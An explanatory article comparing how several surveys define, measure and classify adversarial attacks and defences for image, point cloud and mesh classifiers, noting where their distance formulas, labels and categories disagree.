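# Adversarial attacks and defences for images, point clouds and meshes: how the surveys organise them and where they disagree

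## What are adversarial examples, and how is a change to an image, point cloud or mesh measured?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered to make a trained machine-learning model give a wrong output. In the usual illustration, pixel changes too small for a person to notice make an image classifier (a model that assigns each picture to one of a fixed list of classes) label a photograph of a panda "gibbon". Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported this weakness in image classifiers in 2013. By 2018 and 2019, other researchers had found it in models that take three-dimensional data, such as the laser scans a self-driving car uses to locate the vehicles around it.

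Much of the vocabulary for 3D attacks and defences comes from two surveys. *A Survey of Robustness and Safety of 2D and 3D Deep Learning* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2023; published in *ACM Computing Surveys*, May 2024) covers attacks on both image and 3D models from the attacker's perspective. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on 3D Point Cloud Classification* (Naderi and Bajić, *IEEE Access*, 2023) covers both attacks and defences, but only for classifying 3D shapes. The formulas below follow the preprints of both surveys.

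### What the attacker wants and knows

Write $F$ for the classifier under attack (the victim model), $x$ for the clean input and $x'$ for the altered one. For images, Li and colleagues give the definition that goes back to 2013:

$$\min_{x'} \|x'-x\|_p \quad \text{subject to} \quad F(x') \neq F(x), \quad x' \in [0,1]^m$$

The formula selects the input closest to the original among all those that the model classifies differently from it. The last condition keeps each of the $m$ pixel values within its allowed range, and the double bars stand for a norm, which measures the size of the change.

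Alternatively, attackers fix a perturbation budget $\epsilon$, the largest change they allow, and search within it for the input that maximises the model's loss (its numerical measure of error). The fast gradient sign method, a one-step attack on image models, is an example. Both approaches need a distance measure, and the choice of measure affects which input is closest or which inputs are within the budget.

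The broad definition does not require the change to be invisible. Li and colleagues include changes that a person can see but that preserve the meaning, such as a shift in colour, and they cite Gilmer and colleagues' division of changes into imperceptible, content-preserving and unconstrained. Naderi and Bajić begin by describing attacks as imperceptible to the human eye, which does not fit well with some of the attacks they list later. In one of these, from *Generating 3D Adversarial Point Clouds*, Xiang, Qi and Li (2018) attached small balls and miniature aeroplanes to the scan of an object. The added objects are easy to see, but the hope was that a person would think nothing of them.

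An untargeted attack succeeds when the model gives any wrong answer, while a targeted attack must produce a particular wrong answer $t$, so the condition in the formula becomes $F(x') = t$. Naderi and Bajić describe two common ways to choose $t$. The attacker can take the wrong class to which the model already gives the highest probability, which is probably the easiest to reach. Alternatively, the attacker can draw a wrong class at random, which is harder to reach but may do more damage than a mild error such as misreading a motorcycle as a bicycle. Xiang and colleagues reported only targeted attacks, reasoning that untargeted ones are easier. An attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attack's goal, is therefore hard to interpret without knowing that goal.

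A threat model states what an attacker wants and can change, and also what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the victim model's architecture and parameters, and so can calculate how the output responds to a small change in each input number. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees at most the model's outputs, which may be a confidence score for every class or just the winning label. The label alone gives the attacker far less information. Grey-box attacks lie somewhere between. Neither survey claims that the borders are sharp, and Naderi and Bajić point out that an attacker with full access who uses only part of it could count as grey-box. Most point cloud attacks are white-box; 25 of the 27 attacks in Naderi and Bajić's table of popular methods are white-box only.

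Adversarial examples are inputs to a trained model. Attackers can also tamper with training data to make a model fail later (poisoning) or to plant a hidden trigger (backdoors). Li and colleagues treat these attacks as separate threats.

### Grids, sets and surfaces

An image of a given size is a fixed grid of pixels. A digital attack can change the pixels' values but cannot add or remove pixels, so each pixel in the altered image corresponds to the one in the same row and column of the original.

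A point cloud is a set of points in 3D space, each with coordinates $(x, y, z)$. Depth cameras produce point clouds, as does LiDAR, which measures distance with laser pulses. A computer stores the points as a list, but their order has no meaning, so Qi, Su and colleagues (2016) point out in *PointNet* that a network taking $n$ points must give the same answer for all $n!$ orderings. Besides shifting points, an attacker has the new options of adding them anywhere in space or deleting them. Some image attacks, however, don't work on point clouds. One family of attacks starts from a pixel-by-pixel weighted average of two images. Li and colleagues note that the same operation on two point clouds deforms the shape, because point 10 of a chair has no natural counterpart in a table.

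A mesh also connects its points, called vertices, into faces, usually triangles, which form a surface. Moving one vertex tilts or stretches every triangle that shares it. If the attacker leaves the connections unchanged, each vertex can be matched to its original position, so its displacement is easy to measure, much like a change to a pixel. But triangles can also fold over or cut through one another, which no single vertex's displacement shows.

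Li and colleagues classify an attack as two- or three-dimensional by the data the model receives, regardless of what the attacker handled to produce them. For example, they count an attack as two-dimensional if the victim model is given a photograph of a 3D-printed turtle with an adversarial pattern on its shell.

### The usual victim models and test data

Naderi and Bajić name three networks as the most frequent victims in point cloud research: PointNet, PointNet++ and DGCNN. PointNet processes each point separately and then combines the results with a single operation:

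$$f(x_1,\dots,x_n) = \gamma\left(\max_{i} h(x_i)\right)$$

A small network $h$ turns each point into a list of $K$ numbers. Max-pooling keeps the largest value in each of the $K$ positions across all points, and another network $\gamma$ turns the resulting list into a class. *Advances in Set Function Learning* (2025) explains that the order of the points does not affect the output because a maximum does not depend on order. At most $K$ points, those that supply the maxima, are enough to determine the output. Qi and colleagues call these the critical points and prove that the output does not change if other points are removed, or if extra points are added within certain limits.

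They offered the theorem as an explanation of why PointNet copes well with missing and noisy points. But the guarantee only covers changes that leave the critical points in place, and an attacker can target those points. Xiang and colleagues chose to attack PointNet partly because of its reputation for robustness, and their targeted attacks reached a 100% success rate by shifting existing points.

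PointNet's weakness as a classifier is that it processes each point in isolation until the very last step. *PointNet++* (Qi, Yi and colleagues, 2017) addressed this by working from small regions up to large ones. Its network picks a spread-out subset of points as centres, groups the points within a set radius of each centre, runs a small PointNet on each group, and then repeats the procedure on the results. DGCNN, introduced in *Dynamic Graph CNN for Learning on Point Clouds* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2018), instead links every point to its $k$ nearest neighbours. For each link, the network combines the point's position with the offset to its neighbour, and it takes a maximum over the links. It then rebuilds the links at the next layer, choosing neighbours by similarity in the features computed so far instead of distance in space. In both designs, moving or deleting a point alters the features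 of its neighbours as well as its own.

Most experiments use ModelNet40, a set of 12,311 computer-aided design meshes in 40 categories of mostly man-made objects, with 9,843 for training and 2,468 for testing. To get point clouds, researchers typically sample 1,024 points from each mesh's surface, then centre and scale the cloud to fit inside a ball of radius 1. The shapes are complete and clean, which real scans seldom are. Uy, Pham and colleagues (2019) therefore built ScanObjectNN, presented in *Revisiting Point Cloud Classification*, from scans of real rooms in which objects have bits of background attached or parts hidden. According to *Let Images Give You More* (2022), it has only 2,902 objects in 15 categories, and its hardest variant shifts, rotates and rescales them to yield 11,416 training and 2,882 test samples.

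The choice of dataset affects attack success rates. Liu, Yu and Su (2019), in *Extending Adversarial Attacks and Defenses to Deep 3D Point Cloud Classifiers*, observed that even people find some ModelNet40 classes, such as chair and stool, hard to tell apart. They hand-picked 16 classes with more distinctive shapes. The same untargeted attack on PointNet succeeded 90.1% of the time on all 40 classes, but 74.2% of the time on the 16. Some of a model's apparent fragility is therefore due to similarity between its classes.

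### Norms, for when every part has a partner

Let $\delta = x' - x$ be the list of changes, one for each number in the input. Three norms recur:

$$\|\delta\|_0 = \text{number of non-zero } \delta_i, \qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}, \qquad \|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|$$

Suppose an attacker changes three pixel values by 0.3, −0.4 and 0. The ℓ0 norm of this change is 2, because two values changed. The ℓ2 norm, or ordinary straight-line distance, is 0.5, and the ℓ∞ norm, the largest single change, is 0.4. A limit on the ℓ∞ norm lets the attacker alter every pixel slightly, while a limit on the ℓ0 norm allows large changes to a few pixels.

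The same norms work on a point cloud if the attacker only shifts points, but researchers must specify whether they are counting points or coordinates. Under ℓ0, they usually count a point once even if all three of its coordinates change. *Minimal Adversarial Examples for Deep Learning on 3D Point Clouds* (2020) shows a cloud of 1,024 points that PointNet misclassifies after an attack shifts 15 of them. The ℓ0 norm of that change is 15, about 1.5% of the cloud, regardless of how far the points moved.

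An ℓ2 limit can apply to each coordinate, each point or the whole cloud. Liu and colleagues tried all three. For attacks on the whole cloud they used a budget of 1. Spread evenly over 1,024 points, that lets each point move by $1/\sqrt{1024}$, or about 0.03. If only one point moves, it can move by 1, the full radius of the ball that contains the object. When they limited each point separately they used 0.05, which could add up to $0.05 \times \sqrt{1024} = 1.6$ over the cloud but prevents any single point from moving far. In their early tests, success rates for repeated-step attacks differed little between the three schemes, but the shapes differed because the whole-cloud budget allowed stray points far from the object, which people notice and simple filters remove.

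Norms can't measure a change to a point cloud if the number of points changes. Computing $\delta$ means subtracting each original point from its counterpart, and an added point has no counterpart. After a deletion, the lists have different lengths and the subtraction is undefined. The order of the points also affects the norm, even when their number stays the same. If four points at 0, 1, 2 and 3 on a line are listed backwards, the cloud is the same, but subtracting row by row gives changes of 3, 1, −1 and −3 and an ℓ2 norm of about 4.5. When points are only shifted, researchers avoid this problem only because they know which original point each shifted point came from.

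### Chamfer and Hausdorff distance

The standard remedy is to match each point with the nearest point in the other cloud instead of using a fixed pairing. Chamfer distance sums or averages these nearest-point distances, while Hausdorff distance takes the largest. Papers disagree on the other details of these measures.

For an original cloud $P$ and an adversarial cloud $P'$, Li and colleagues print a Chamfer distance that runs in one direction, from the adversarial points to the original ones, and takes an average:

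$$D_C(P,P') = \frac{1}{|P'|}\sum_{p' \in P'} \min_{p \in P} \|p'-p\|_2^2$$

Naderi and Bajić print one that runs in both directions and takes a sum:

$$D_C(P,P') = \sum_{p' \in P'} \min_{p \in P} \|p-p'\|_2^2 + \sum_{p \in P} \min_{p' \in P'} \|p-p'\|_2^2$$

They add that one may average over the number of points. Their Hausdorff distance reads

$$D_H(P,P') = \max_{p \in P}\, \min_{p' \in P'} \|p-p'\|_2^2$$

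This formula measures the distance from each original point to the nearest adversarial one. The next sentence in their preprint describes the reverse, from each adversarial point to the nearest original one. Xiang and colleagues, whose attack both surveys discuss, give the formula that matches this description: $\max_{p' \in P'} \min_{p \in P} \|p'-p\|_2^2$.

For example, the original points might lie at 0, 1, 2 and 3 on a line. Attack A adds a fifth point one unit directly above the point at 3, and Attack B only deletes the point at 3.

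Under the one-sided average, the distance for attack A is 1/5, or 0.2, because four adversarial points have a gap of 0 and one has a gap of 1. The distance for attack B is 0, because all three remaining points sit on original points. The two-sided sum is 1 for both attacks. In attack A, the new point contributes 1 and the original points contribute nothing. In attack B, the deleted point contributes 1 because the nearest remaining point, at 2, is one unit away.

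| Measure | A: adds a point | B: deletes a point |
|---|---|---|
| Chamfer, one-sided average (Li and colleagues) | 0.2 | 0 |
| Chamfer, two-sided sum (Naderi and Bajić) | 1 | 1 |
| Chamfer, two-sided, each direction averaged | 0.2 | 0.25 |
| Hausdorff, formula in Naderi and Bajić | 0 | 1 |
| Hausdorff, text of Naderi and Bajić; formula of Xiang and colleagues | 1 | 0 |
| Hausdorff, larger of the two directions | 1 | 1 |

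Depending on the row, the attack that changed the cloud more is A, B or neither. The zeros are dangerous because they can hide large changes. Under the one-sided average, an attacker could delete half the cloud, or all but one point, and the distance would remain 0. Under the Hausdorff formula as Naderi and Bajić print it, an attacker could add any number of points, however far away, and the distance would also remain 0.

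Xiang and colleagues used the one-sided form for attacks that add points. They did not allow deletion, so that the points would still cover the object's surface. Because every original point stays in place, the gaps in the other direction are all 0, and they say they left that term out for this reason. Li and colleagues give the formula while describing the same attack, where leaving the term out does no harm. The formula is misleading if a reader applies it, under the same name, to an attack that deletes or moves points, because the omitted gaps may no longer be 0.

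Whether distances are averaged or summed matters as much as direction once the clouds are of realistic size. Naderi and Bajić report that Yang and colleagues set a Chamfer budget of 0.02 for one of their attacks. Suppose a cloud has 1,024 points inside a ball of radius 1 and the attacker may only add points. If 0.02 refers to the one-sided average, the attacker can add 20 points, each one unit from the nearest original point, since 20/1,044 is about 0.019. If it refers to the two-sided sum, a single added point can be at most $\sqrt{0.02}$, or about 0.14, from the nearest original point, and at that distance it uses the whole budget. Without the formula, readers can hardly tell from a Chamfer figure how strong an attack was, and two papers with equal figures may have allowed very different changes.

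Xiang and colleagues wrote "Chamfer measurement" rather than "Chamfer distance" because their formula does not satisfy the triangle inequality. A true distance does, which means that going from one place to another by way of a third is never shorter than going direct. Squaring is enough to cause the failure. For single points at 0, 1 and 2, the squared gap from 0 to 2 is 4, but the squared gaps from 0 to 1 and from 1 to 2 add up to only 2. The Hausdorff formulas above also use squared gaps and fail in the same way. The classical Hausdorff distance, which does not square the gaps and takes the larger of the two directions, satisfies the inequality.

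### Measures that take account of the surface

Chamfer and Hausdorff distance compare points with points, whereas a person looking at the object compares surfaces. If the point at 3 in the example slides along the line to 2.5, the one-sided Chamfer average rises to 0.0625, even though the point is still on the line. Liu and colleagues built an attack that moves points in this way. After each step, they projected the moved points back onto the mesh triangles they were sampled from, so the altered cloud still lay on the original surface and only the density of points varied. A measure of distance from the mesh would therefore be zero. The attack succeeded against PointNet in 26.0% of attempts on ModelNet40, compared with 90.1% without that restriction.

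The opposite failure is a cloud whose points have all moved only slightly, but in random directions, so that a smooth surface turns rough at almost no cost in Chamfer distance. Attackers who want natural-looking shapes therefore add further penalties to the distance:

- A curvature term, as in the attack GeoA³ by Wen and colleagues, penalises an altered cloud whose surface bends differently from the original at corresponding places.
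- A nearest-neighbour term, which Tsai and colleagues used, penalises points that end up far from their own closest neighbours, and so discourages strays.
- A Laplacian term, common in attacks on meshes, penalises a vertex that departs from the average position of the vertices joined to it, so that a spike costs more than a broad, shallow dent.

These terms make shapes look better on average, but they don't guarantee that any particular shape will look better. Li and colleagues observe that the objects Tsai and colleagues produced for 3D printing still had rough surfaces, even though the method used combined Chamfer distance with the nearest-neighbour term.

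## How do the surveys sort attacks and defences, and where do their categories clash?

Researchers were attacking machine-learning models and classifying the attacks well before anyone used the term "adversarial example". Serban, Poll and Visser (2020), in *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition*, date the field to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues edited spam emails to get them past linear filters. Barreno and colleagues then drew up a taxonomy of attacks and defences broad enough to include adversarial examples when these appeared. Serban and colleagues complain that researchers writing about neural networks seem unaware of this earlier work and overlook the importance of threat models. Survey authors have since made up their own categories, so surveys can put the same attack or defence in different categories.

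### The surveys in order

Naveed Akhtar and Ajmal Mian surveyed attacks and defences in computer vision up to the start of 2018. They grouped attacks by task, and defences by whether they change the training or inputs, change the network, or use an external add-on. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (Akhtar, Mian and colleagues, 2021) presents itself as the sequel to that survey, which it describes as the first peer-reviewed one on the subject. More than 3,000 papers had appeared in between, so it mainly covers peer-reviewed work from leading venues. It starts with "first-generation" attacks from before 2018, most of them on image classifiers, then covers newer attacks on classifiers, on other tasks such as object tracking, and in the physical world. This order helps readers find out which older method a new one builds on, or whether anyone has attacked a particular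 kind of system.

Serban and colleagues cover only object recognition, but they compare attacks more systematically. They sort 28 attacks by the attacker's goal, knowledge and strategy. A strategy combines a type of change (noise, or a geometric transformation such as a rotation) with a type of algorithm. The algorithm may be optimisation, a generative model that learns to produce perturbations, or sensitivity analysis, which measures how much each input number contributes to the output. Sorting by several properties at once shows which combinations nobody seems to have tried. For example, Serban and colleagues found no generative attacks in black-box settings. But a gap can also mean that the survey missed an attack, since Li and colleagues describe a generative black-box attack, AdvGAN, from 2018.

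Naderi and Bajić first posted their survey in July 2023. They list 25 earlier surveys, on subjects ranging from images and audio to graphs and physical attacks, and none of them focuses on 3D data. They mark the 2018 survey as covering only attacks, although its authors say it covers defences too. They sort attacks in four ways: by method, by whether the altered points lie on or off the object's surface, by the attacker's knowledge, and by whether the attack is targeted. They divide defences into data-focused and model-focused.

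Li and colleagues followed in October 2023 with a survey of over 170 papers, all on attacks. They sort first by whether the victim model takes 2D or 3D data, then by algorithm, with separate sections for physical attacks. They claim to be the first to investigate attacks on 3D models systematically, and do not cite Naderi and Bajić's preprint. It had been public for only three months, so the two teams probably worked in parallel. Naderi and Bajić had already covered point cloud classifiers, so the claim is wrong there. It is more reasonable for attacks on the LiDAR systems of self-driving cars, which their preprint left out.

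The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published an edition of AI 100-2, its taxonomy of adversarial machine learning as a whole, in March 2025. It separates predictive systems, such as classifiers, from generative ones, such as chatbots, and then sorts attacks by the stage of the system's life and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Adversarial examples come under "evasion", meaning attacks on a model already in use. The taxonomy gives engineers and regulators a common vocabulary for telling evasion from poisoning or the theft of private data. But it does little to distinguish one point cloud attack from another, since nearly all of them are white-box evasion.

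*Securing (Vision-Based) Autonomous Systems*, by Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri, also looks at whole systems, namely self-driving vehicles and robots. It covers 237 publications, selected from work published up to May 2025. It sorts attacks in three grids: by stage (data, training or use), by layer of the system (perception, planning or control), and by the weakness exploited and its consequences. A safety engineer can use these grids to trace how a misread road sign might lead to a dangerous manoeuvre, which is difficult with a list of algorithms. But the survey says little about 3D data. Its search terms included "LiDAR", but it excluded work unrelated to vision, and it describes industry practice against LiDAR attacks as relatively mature.

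| Survey | Scope | How it sorts attacks | How it sorts defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Akhtar and Mian (2018) | Computer vision | Task; physical attacks apart | Changed training or input, changed network, add-on |
| Akhtar and colleagues (2021) | Computer vision since 2018 | Generation, then task | Hardening the model, detecting attacks, cleaning the image |
| Serban and colleagues (2020) | Object recognition in images | Goal, knowledge, strategy | Guards, or defences by design |
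| Naderi and Bajić (2023) | Point cloud classification | Method, location, knowledge, target | Data-focused or model-focused |
| Li and colleagues (2023) | 2D and 3D vision, digital and physical | Model's input, then mostly algorithm | Not covered |
| NIST AI 100-2 (2025) | Predictive and generative AI | Life-cycle stage, goal, capability, knowledge | By the attack they address |
| Lopez Pellicer and colleagues | Vision-based autonomous systems | Life-cycle stage, system layer, exposure and impact | Mechanism, with a score for practical use |

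### Two dimensions or three?

Li and colleagues sort attacks by the model's input, so they class the 3D-printed turtle as a 2D attack. This rule is useful to defenders. A filter that cleans up images might help against the turtle as well as against edited pixels, but a filter that removes stray points from a point cloud could not, because the model never receives a point cloud.

From the attacker's side, however, the rule separates very similar attacks. In MeshAdv, Xiao and colleagues deformed the mesh of a car and used rendered images of it to hide the car from a camera-based detector. Tu and colleagues shaped a mesh that hides a car from a LiDAR-based detector when placed on its roof, an attack that Li and colleagues call Rooftop. Both teams adjusted the vertices of a mesh and used a Laplacian penalty to keep its surface smooth. The survey nevertheless lists MeshAdv among the 2D attacks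 and Rooftop among the 3D ones, so a reader interested in mesh attacks needs both halves of it.

The rule also has no obvious place for an attack on two kinds of input. Camdar-adv, by Chen and Huang, combines an adversarial mesh aimed at LiDAR with a flat patch aimed at the camera, but Li and colleagues list it only as a 3D attack. Lopez Pellicer and colleagues point out that autonomous systems often combine data from several sensors, so such cases may become common.

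### Added, dropped, shifted or transformed

For point clouds, Naderi and Bajić also record whether the attacker adds, drops or shifts points. The type of change determines whether ordinary norms can measure it. It also affects which defences make sense, because a filter can delete added points but can't restore dropped ones.

Li and colleagues rejected this rule because some 3D attacks do not start from a point cloud. Their two examples are attacks on a mesh and on a volumetric network, which divides space into small cells called voxels. The objection is sound in principle, since bending a mesh does not simply add, drop or shift points, but the examples give it only weak support. The volumetric attack, by Wicker and Kwiatkowska, removes the most important points one after another until the model changes its answer, and Naderi and Bajić file it under "drop". The mesh attack, by Cao and colleagues,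 targets a LiDAR system that receives points, although the attacker controls them only indirectly, through the shape of the object.

A bigger problem is that authors can apply the labels wrongly. Liu, Yu and Su (2019), in *Adversarial Shape Perturbations on 3D Point Clouds*, devised three attacks that deform an object visibly:

- "Perturbation resampling" moves points to fool the model, estimates the surface of the resulting shape, and spreads the less influential points evenly over it.
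- "Adversarial sticks" attaches thin line segments to the object.
- "Adversarial sinks" draws surrounding points towards a few chosen ones.

Naderi and Bajić classify all three attacks as "add", but Liu and colleagues state that the attacks only shift points. The sticks attack is the easiest to mistake for an addition, because its formula joins the original cloud to a set of points sampled along the sticks. In practice, the attackers kept some of the original points in place and moved the rest onto the sticks, so the total did not change. Naderi and Bajić themselves define an attack that keeps the number of points constant as a shift. A defender who relied on their "add" label might look for extra points that aren't there.

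The surveys use the word "transform" even less consistently. Naderi and Bajić define a transform attack as one that converts the cloud into another representation, such as a set of frequencies, changes it there and converts it back. But their table lists AdvPC and LG-GAN as transform attacks, and by their own account neither works that way. Li and colleagues use "3D transformation" to mean a rigid movement such as a rotation. Naderi and Bajić also discuss a rotation attack, but under "point shift".

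### Gradients and optimisation

Solving an optimisation problem means finding the input that best meets some aim, such as fooling the model with the smallest change. Most white-box attackers do this with gradients, which measure how the output changes when the input changes slightly, so the "gradient-based" and "optimisation-based" categories overlap.

The surveys classify even some well-known image attacks differently. DeepFool repeatedly estimates how far an image is from the boundary of its class and moves it in that direction. Serban and colleagues class it as an optimisation attack, whereas Li and colleagues group it with the fast-gradient attacks. The elastic-net attack, which penalises two norms of the change at once, is an optimisation attack for Li and colleagues but a form of sensitivity analysis for Serban and colleagues. For 3D attacks, Li and colleagues drop the distinction between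 fast-gradient and optimisation attacks and use a single category, "gradient-based optimization methods".

Naderi and Bajić distinguish gradient-based attacks, which they say rely on the model's gradients, from optimisation-based attacks, which they say use its logits (the raw scores it gives each class). This doesn't separate the attacks well in practice, because attackers usually compute gradients of those scores. For example, they explain the Joint Gradient Based Attack by Ma and colleagues under gradient-based strategies but mark it "optimized" in their table.

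A clearer distinction comes from Hamdi, Rojas and colleagues (2019), in *AdvPC*, who separate soft constraints from hard ones. With a soft constraint, the attacker adds the size of the change to the quantity to minimise, as a penalty with some weight $\lambda$:

$$\min_{\Delta}\; f(X+\Delta) + \lambda\, D(X, X+\Delta)$$

Here $X$ is the original cloud, $\Delta$ the change to it, $D$ a distance measure, and $f$ a loss that falls as the attack gets closer to its goal. With a hard constraint, the attacker minimises $f$ alone and keeps the distance within the perturbation budget.

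Under a soft constraint, an example that is harder to attack can be changed more than others, so a high success rate may come with greater distortion. Hamdi and colleagues prefer the hard constraint because it allows a fair comparison between attacks under the same limit on distortion. Their attack takes its loss from the Carlini and Wagner attack, the standard optimisation-based method, and its constraint from projected gradient descent, the standard gradient-based method, so each of Naderi and Bajić's two categories would describe only part of it.

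### ShapeAdv and AdvPC

The two surveys use the name ShapeAdv for different attacks. In Naderi and Bajić's survey, it is a 2020 attack by Lee and colleagues that uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an input into a short code and rebuilds the input from it. The attacker changes the code so that the network builds a deformed shape. Li and colleagues' survey uses the name for the paper by Liu and colleagues that includes the sticks and sinks attacks. Naderi and Bajić also cover that paper but give its attacks separate names, while Li and colleagues do not cite Lee and colleagues. Someone comparing the surveys by attack name would therefore match two unrelated methods, and might credit one with the other's success rate.

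The surveys by Li and colleagues and by Naderi and Bajić both place AdvPC among the generative attacks, but they describe it differently. Li and colleagues write that it uses a generative adversarial network (GAN), which trains one network to produce examples and another to tell them from real data. AdvPC has no such pair of networks. Hamdi and colleagues trained an ordinary autoencoder to rebuild clean point clouds and then froze it. For each cloud, they searched for small shifts of the points that fool the classifier both directly and after the autoencoder has rebuilt the altered cloud. Naderi and Bajić correctly mention an autoencoder but wrongly say that the attackers trained it to fool the classifier. Calling the attack generative is misleading because the autoencoder only helps to guide the search and does not generate the adversarial cloud.

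Naderi and Bajić also contradict themselves about the goals of four attacks. In their table, AdvPC, Lee and colleagues' ShapeAdv, LG-GAN and GeoA³ are all targeted. In their text, all four are examples of non-targeted attacks. The original papers settle most of this:

- AdvPC is mainly untargeted. Hamdi and colleagues say so, and their method can also handle a chosen target.
- GeoA³ is targeted. Wen and colleagues describe its loss as a targeted one in *Geometry-Aware Generation of Adversarial Point Clouds* (2019).
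- LG-GAN is targeted, as the phrase "flexible targeted attack" in its title indicates.

So the text is right about AdvPC, and the table is right about GeoA³ and LG-GAN. The survey's only clue about ShapeAdv is that Lee and colleagues used the Carlini and Wagner loss. Naderi and Bajić define this loss with a target label, but AdvPC uses it without a fixed target, so the loss alone doesn't show whether ShapeAdv is targeted.

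Li and colleagues label the goals of AdvPC, GeoA³ and LG-GAN correctly, but their table and text disagree elsewhere. They list ITA, a 2022 attack by Liu and Hu that moves points along the surface normals, as a GAN attack in the table but discuss it with the gradient-based methods in the text. They mark AOF, which alters the low-frequency part of a shape, as physical in the table but describe it in the section on digital attacks. Only eight of the table's 22 entries are marked physical, so even one such error changes how much physical testing researchers appear to have done.

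Readers can still use either survey to find attacks and learn roughly how each one works. But for a comparison that depends on a label, such as the average success rate of targeted attacks, they need to check the original papers.

### On or off the surface

Naderi and Bajić distinguish between on-surface and off-surface attacks to capture how conspicuous a change is. They suggest that off-surface attacks may be easier to detect, since the cloud departs more obviously from its original shape. A drop attack is always on-surface because the remaining points do not move. Most other attacks can fall into either category depending on their settings, since the same method can keep points close to the surface with a small perturbation budget and scatter them with a large one.

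The on-surface label can be unreliable. Naderi and Bajić say that the Chamfer budget of 0.2 in Yang and colleagues' attacks is rather high and could push points off the surface, but earlier in the same survey they give the budget as 0.02. They also list AdvPC as on-surface, reasoning that its autoencoder brings stray points back towards natural shapes. But in AdvPC, Hamdi and colleagues give the victim model the altered cloud without rebuilding it first, so only the budget limits how far its points can be from the surface.

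Liu and colleagues instead divide attacks into "distributional" attacks, which make changes too small to notice, usually by moving every point slightly, and "shape" attacks, which make larger, connected changes in a few places. They argue that small scattered changes are easily lost when a system filters its input, and found that some of their shape attacks still worked after defenders had removed suspicious points. Naderi and Bajić label all three of these shape attacks off-surface. An attack can therefore be easy for a person to see but hard for a filter to remove, because the filter removes isolated points and a continuous bulge has none. Liu and colleagues also expected shape attacks to be easier to build as real objects, but tested them only digitally.

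### What the attacker knows

All the surveys distinguish white-box from black-box attacks, but they disagree about attackers with partial knowledge of the model. Serban and colleagues observe that researchers often treat these grey-box attacks as a special case of black-box ones. Akhtar and colleagues instead call them "restricted knowledge white-box" attacks and reserve "black-box" for attackers who know nothing about the model beyond its predictions. An attack by someone who knows a model's architecture but not its parameters could therefore count as black-box under the first convention and white-box under the second, so shares of black-box attacks from different surveys are not directly comparable.

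Transferred attacks cause a similar problem. Hamdi and colleagues designed AdvPC to work on networks that the attacker can't inspect. They compute the change with full access to one network and then try it on others. Naderi and Bajić call AdvPC white-box but ITA black-box, although both attacks aim to transfer to other models. Each label describes only part of the process. A threat model for a transferred attack should state separately what the attacker knows about the network used to make the example and about the network it is meant to fool.

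Sorting attacks by what the attacker knows is still the most useful way to judge how realistic a threat is, since attackers outside the laboratory rarely have the model's parameters. Serban and colleagues add that the system under attack includes any preprocessing of the input. An attacker who knows everything about a point cloud classifier can still fail if a filter they don't know about removes the altered points first.

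### Defences

Serban and colleagues sort defences by where they act. "Guards" act on the input before it reaches the model, either by detecting adversarial examples or by transforming every input to weaken any attack. Defences "by design" change the model through adversarial training, a new architecture or certification (proof that no adversarial example exists within stated limits). Naderi and Bajić instead sort defences by whether they work mainly on the data or on the model.

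Adversarial training could count as a data defence or a model defence, because it changes the training data in order to change the model. Naderi and Bajić class it as data-focused, while Serban and colleagues class it as a defence by design. Akhtar and Mian had made a similar choice to Naderi and Bajić's in 2018, when they grouped changes to training with changes to inputs.

The choice of rule affects whether researchers appear to work mostly on data or mostly on models. Naderi and Bajić's table lists 17 defences for point clouds: 13 are data-focused, three are model-focused and one combines the two. Five of the 13 clean or transform the input, and the other eight change what the model trains on. Under Serban and colleagues' rule, only those five would be guards and the remaining 12 would be defences by design, which would suggest that most of the work is on models.

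Serban and colleagues' rule is more practical for someone who runs a finished model, because it shows which defences require retraining. It is also consistent with their ratings of 45 image defences. They gave all 19 guards the lowest of three grades for strength, and gave the highest to Madry and colleagues' version of adversarial training and to most certified defences. These grades are Serban and colleagues' own judgements from 2020. Naderi and Bajić's rule is more helpful to a researcher who wants to keep a particular network architecture, since most data-focused defences leave it unchanged.

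Even so, Naderi and Bajić don't apply their categories consistently. They list training on clouds with added noise as data-focused in the table but as model-focused in the text. Defense-PointNet trains on adversarial examples, yet they class it as model-focused because it also splits the network into parts with separate losses. They have no category for certified defences. PointGuard, which its inventors present as provably robust, classifies many random subsets of a point cloud and takes a majority vote. Naderi and Bajić place it among miscellaneous input transformations and do not mention the proof, so a reader looking for a defence with a guarantee could easily miss it.

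## How do attacks on image models work?

An image consists of many numbers, so tiny changes to all of them can add up to a large change in a model's output. Suppose a linear classifier multiplies each of 1,000 pixel values by a weight, adds up the results and labels the image "cat" if the total is positive. Every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01, and the total for one photograph is 0.2. The attacker may change each pixel by up to 8/255, or about 0.031, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). If the attacker lowers every pixel with a positive weight and raises every pixel with a negative one, the total falls by 1,000 × 0.01 × 0.031, or about 0.31. The new total is about −0.11, so the classifier no longer labels the image "cat", although no pixel has changed visibly.

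Random noise of the same size would typically move the total by only about 0.01, because most of the increases and decreases cancel out. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) made the general argument in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. If the weights have average size $m$ and the image has $n$ pixels, a change of at most $\epsilon$ per pixel can move the score by $\epsilon m n$. The possible change in score therefore grows with the number of pixels, even though $\epsilon$ stays the same. They argued that deep networks, though not linear overall, behave linearly enough around a given image for the same attack to work.

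### Gradient attacks

In a network, the gradient of the loss takes the place of the fixed weights. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, moves every pixel by the full budget in whichever direction raises the loss:

$$x' = x + \epsilon \,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Here $L$ is the loss, $\theta$ the model's parameters and $y$ the correct class. The attack needs only one gradient calculation. For the panda picture, $\epsilon$ was no larger than the smallest step an 8-bit image can store. On MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits, an $\epsilon$ of 0.25 made one network misclassify 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6%. People could still read the digits, because the originals are almost pure black and white.

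The gradient is only accurate near the starting image, so a single long step can overshoot. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (Akhtar and Mian, 2018) cites error rates of 63–69% on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, when the limit on changes to each pixel ranged from 2 to 32 levels out of 255. Raising the limit 16-fold therefore helped the attacker very little.

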